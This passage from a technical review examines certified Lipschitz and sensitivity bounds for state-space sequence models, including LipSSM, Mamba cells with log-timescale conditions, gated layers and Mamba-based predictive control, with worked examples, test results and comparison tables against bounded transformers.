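| Training time | 83 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Approximate rank among published results | 6th | 16th |

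The total bound in this test was learned, starting from 1, so the results do not show how much a small prescribed bound would reduce accuracy. The nonlinear functions were gated linear units, which multiply one projection of their input by the sigmoid of another. The sigmoid is at most 1, so each unit has a finite gain, but like other products it has no global Lipschitz bound. The certificate can therefore limit the size of the output but not the distance between the outputs of two runs.

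### LipSSM

Like the layer-wise LMIs for feed-forward networks, *LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) passes a weighted norm from layer to layer, which avoids the product of layer bounds. It builds on *LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which covers convolutional networks, whose memory ends after a fixed number of steps.

Each layer has a matrix Q, which corresponds to Xₖ in the layer-wise LMIs. If Q₋ is the matrix of the previous layer, every layer satisfies

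δh⁺ᵀPδh⁺ − δhᵀPδh + δyᵀQδy ≤ δuᵀQ₋δu,

where δu, δy and δh are the differences between two runs in input, output and state, and δh⁺ is the next state difference. This is the energy inequality of the bounded real lemma with Q₋ in place of γ²I. Adding it over time cancels the stored energies, and the layers then chain together as before.

Two layers without memory are enough to show the benefit. Let their weight matrices be diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), each followed by a function with slopes in [0, 1]. The product of the norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 100. With Q = diag(0.01, 100) between the layers, each layer satisfies its inequality and the bound is 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant if the functions have slope 1 somewhere.

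The free parametrization starts from a matrix with spectral norm at most 1. For this, Yoshino and colleagues use a Cayley transform,

M = (I + K + Y)⁻¹(I − K − Y),

where Kᵀ = −K and Y has no negative eigenvalue. For a single number, K is zero and M is (1 − y)/(1 + y), which lies between −1 and 1 for every y ≥ 0. They split M into four blocks and rescale these with P, Q and Q₋ to obtain A, B, C and D.

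A numerical test of the LipSSM theorem set the bound to 1 and searched for the weights and inputs with the largest sensitivity. For networks with up to eight layers and 32 states per layer, the largest sensitivities found were all between 0.996 and 1. Because the search chose the weights as well as the inputs, this shows that some LipSSM networks come within 0.4% of the bound. The sensitivity of a trained network may be far below it.

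A second test used a simulated system with one state, xₜ = αxₜ₋₁ + uₜ, and output tanh(xₜ). Two-layer LipSSM and LipKernel models, both with bound 10, learned it from 5,000 sequences of 100 steps. The table gives the squared error relative to the size of the true output.

| α | Bound needed | LipSSM error | LipSSM measured sensitivity | Best LipKernel error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0005 | 1.1 | 0.129 |
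| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0006 | 1.9 | 0.175 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.0031 | 6.0 | 0.430 |

LipSSM had 50 parameters and the best LipKernel model had 94. The comparison favours LipSSM, because the simulated system is itself a linear recurrence followed by a function with slopes in [0, 1]. Limited memory cannot explain LipKernel's error at α = 0.1, where an input has lost 99.9% of its effect on the state after three steps. LipKernel's training or parametrization must therefore be partly responsible. LipSSM took about 100 minutes to train, compared with 10 for LipKernel, and ran about ten times slower.

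### A bounded controller in a loop

If a physical system has gain at most g, prescribing a controller gain below 1/g guarantees a stable feedback loop by the small-gain theorem. Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026), in *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, apply this to wheeled robots with a diagonal L2RU controller. They calculate a gain of 18.573 for one robot and train a three-layer controller with a bound just below 1/18.573, or about 0.054. In simulation, the controller moved four robots to their goals without hitting obstacles or each other. They report no appreciable loss of expressivity, but did not compare the controller with an unbounded one.

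The robot model as printed cannot have a gain of 18.573. It adds each step's motion to the current position, so a single brief push moves the robot permanently. The input then has finite energy but the position has infinite energy, so the gain is infinite. The guarantee needs another controller that first stabilizes the robot around its goal, and the printed equations do not include one.

### Selective models

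Mamba, the best-known selective state-space model, computes part of its recurrence from the input. Each block splits into many scalar recurrences, which Humphries and Midgley call cells. For a cell with decay rate λ > 0, one step is

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − aₜ)cₜ, with aₜ = exp(−λΔₜ) and cₜ = Bₜuₜ/λ.

The model computes the timescale Δₜ and the factor Bₜ from the current input, and uₜ is a function of the block's input. A large Δₜ moves the cell's state to cₜ, and a small Δₜ preserves it.

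The bounded real lemma no longer applies, because aₜ differs between two runs. No global constraint limits a product, so bounding aₜhₜ₋₁ and Bₜuₜ requires bounds on their factors. The LayerNorm at the start of the block provides these, because its outputs lie in a known bounded set. Applying interval arithmetic to the operations that follow gives a number M with |cₜ| ≤ M. Each new state is a weighted average of the old state and cₜ, so a state that starts in [−M, M] stays there.

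Two runs with bounded states can still drift apart if small errors accumulate. Suppose λΔ is 0.0001 in one run and 0.01 higher in the other. The decay factors then differ by about 100 times the first run's input weight, 1 − aₜ. The state decays slowly, so such errors can add up over many steps. For this reason, an earlier bound by Liang Cao and colleagues grows in proportion to the sequence length unless the timescale has a positive lower limit.

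Humphries and Midgley measure the change in timescale as a ratio. If the two timescales differ by at most a factor e^ρ at every step, the decay factors differ by at most

(e^ρ − 1)(1 − aₜ).

A change of up to 10% in Δ thus moves the decay factor by at most 0.1 times the input weight, however small that weight is. Let η be the largest change in cₜ. Subtracting the two recurrences shows that the gap gₜ = |hₜ − h̃ₜ| between the runs satisfies

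gₜ ≤ aₜgₜ₋₁ + (1 − aₜ)E, with E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1).

The right side is a weighted average of the previous gap and E, so if the runs start from the same state within M, the gap does not exceed E at any sequence length.

The bound is close to optimal for small changes. Humphries and Midgley construct runs whose gap comes arbitrarily close to η + 2M·tanh(ρ/2), which is about half of E when η = 0 and ρ is small. A numerical search found no larger gap, but whether one exists is an open question.

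### Tests on market data

Humphries and Midgley trained a model on stock-market orders to predict the price change over the next 100 updates, using two Mamba blocks with roughly 65,000 parameters. One version kept the timescale between 0.001 and 0.1, and the other used Mamba's softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), which can come arbitrarily close to zero.

For each block, the table gives certified bounds on the ratio of the change in output to the change in normalized input, measured by the largest coordinate. The last column uses an additive condition instead of the ratio condition and has no lower limit on the timescale.

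| Timescale | Block | Ratio condition, any length | Additive condition, 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.1 | first | 9.3 million | 5.0 billion |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | second | 6.1 million | 3.3 billion |
| Softplus | first | 18.5 million | 359 billion |
| Softplus | second | 14.6 million | 287 billion |

With the limited timescale, the additive bound is tighter than the new bound for about the first 8 steps. With a certified lower limit on the timescale, the additive bound stops growing at 22 to 23 times the new bound. For the softplus version, the smallest certified limit is about 10⁻²¹, which is too small to help.

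All of these bounds are too large to be useful. A bound of 9.3 million allows a change of one millionth in the normalized input to move the output by about 9. The new bounds were between 300,000 and 3.2 million times larger than the sensitivity that gradient attacks found. Comparisons with random perturbations suggest that the final gate and output projection loosen the bound by a factor of up to 147, and the recurrence by a factor of up to 39.

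Most of the gap comes from covering every possible input. When Humphries and Midgley computed a bound around one actual input, the bound was at most 12.7 times the attack result for changes up to 10⁻⁴. At a known input, the timescale is also known, so the ratio and additive conditions give almost the same bound.

### Where the log-timescale bound applies

The theorem requires a diagonal A and real decay factors between 0 and 1, which excludes Mamba-3 because its recurrence uses complex numbers. Released Mamba code also replaces the input term (1 − aₜ)cₜ with λΔₜcₜ, which is larger. Humphries and Midgley extend the theorem to this version if the timescale has an upper limit, but they did not test it. With λ = 17, the largest decay rate in their limited-timescale model, and Δ up to 0.1, the replacement roughly triples the part of the bound that comes from the timescale.

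The certificates also leave out LayerNorm's steep worst-case slope, because they start at the normalized input of a single block.

Finite precision creates another gap. In 32-bit arithmetic, every step adds a rounding error, and a slowly decaying cell can accumulate about 1,100 of them. For input changes of 10⁻⁶, the possible rounding error exceeded the certified state change in 49% of the cells in one block and 61% in the other. The slowest cells have decay factors of about 0.9991, which round to exactly 1 in the 16-bit format bfloat16, so the computed state no longer decays and the theorem does not apply.

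### Gated state-space layers

Pethick gives a bound for gated state-space layers that also does not depend on sequence length:

(s_O s_V / (1 − ρ)) · (1 + √d·τ·r_a / (4(1 − ρ))).

Here ρ < 1 bounds the decay factors (unrelated to the timescale ratio above), s_O and s_V are the spectral norms of the output and value matrices, r_a is the length of the longest row of the gate matrix, and √d·τ bounds the length of the normalized input.

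The formula follows from the product rule. Changes in the values enter the state and are multiplied by at most ρ at each step, which gives s_V/(1 − ρ). Changes in the gate are multiplied by a state of norm at most √d·τ·s_V/(1 − ρ). As in Pethick's bound for gated attention, the gate changes by at most r_a/4 times the input change, and these errors also accumulate by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ).

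This bound grows as memory gets longer. With d = 64 and τ, r_a and the spectral norms all set to 1, it is 210 for ρ = 0.9 and about 20,000 for ρ = 0.99. Humphries and Midgley's cell avoids this growth because the weight 1 − aₜ on its input shrinks as its memory lengthens.

### An incomplete argument for Mamba in predictive control

A predictive controller repeatedly forecasts a system's response over the next few steps and chooses the best inputs. Cevaal, de Jong and Lazar (2026), in *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control*, make the forecasts with a 3,418-parameter Mamba network. On a simulated oscillator, the controller had an average tracking error of 0.066 and took 0.018 seconds per decision, compared with 0.072 and 0.20 seconds using an LSTM, an older recurrent network. The Mamba controller also worked on a physical laboratory device.

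Cevaal and colleagues outline a proof that the network is locally Lipschitz. They note that its activation functions are Lipschitz, that the state stays bounded if A is stable, and that a product of two bounded Lipschitz functions is Lipschitz. They don't calculate a Lipschitz constant, and they leave the stability proof to future work.

The difficulty in Mamba is the product of the decay factor and the state, and a bounded state does not by itself keep two runs close. The outline lists the exponential function as a difficulty because its slope is unbounded, but Mamba's exponent is always negative, so the slope is at most 1. Over the fixed horizon of 10 steps, a finite constant exists for any bounded set of inputs because every operation is smooth. A stability proof would need the size of that constant, and a bound for unlimited sequences would need an argument like the ratio condition.

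### Comparison with attention

Fixed recurrences avoid the factor S = ‖A‖R² in the attention bound because their weights on past inputs do not depend on the tokens. They do not avoid the factor √n, because any model that repeats one input at full strength for n steps turns an input of norm 1 into an output of norm √n.

A recurrence can keep its gain at 1 by scaling its input down. For example, h⁺ = 0.999h + 0.001d has gain 1 and a memory of about 1,000 steps, but each input has a weight of at most 0.1% in the state. An attention head, by contrast, can put 90% of its weight on one of 1,000 tokens. Selective models can also raise the weight of an important input, but their recurrence then depends on the input and again contains products of signals.

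The table includes two of the transformers that Newhouse and colleagues trained with enforced bounds. Those bounds use the largest change to any one token, while the L2RU and LipSSM bounds use the Euclidean length of the change over the whole sequence.

| Model | What the bound covers | Parameters | Task | Bound and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2RU | whole model, any length | 1,358 | water tanks | bound chosen in training, no unbounded version for comparison |
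| LipSSM | whole model, any length | 50 | simulated system | bound 10, no unbounded version for comparison |
| Mamba with softplus timescale | one block, any length | about 65,000 in two blocks | market data | bounds of 15 to 19 million, no accuracy lost to a constraint |
| Transformer, σ = 1 | whole model | 145 million | internet text | bound 10, accuracy 21.2% against 39.4% unbounded |
| Transformer, σ = 16 | whole model | 145 million | internet text | bound 10²⁶⁴, accuracy 39.5% |

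None of these papers tests a certified recurrent model on language. Yoshino and colleagues leave larger sequence tasks to future work, and Humphries and Midgley do not certify a released language model. Pethick trained on Shakespeare's text, but his models were attention-based and he did not constrain their weights. It is therefore unknown how much accuracy a recurrent language model would lose under a tight bound. Such a model would still have to pick tokens, so the jumps of greedy decoding would remain.
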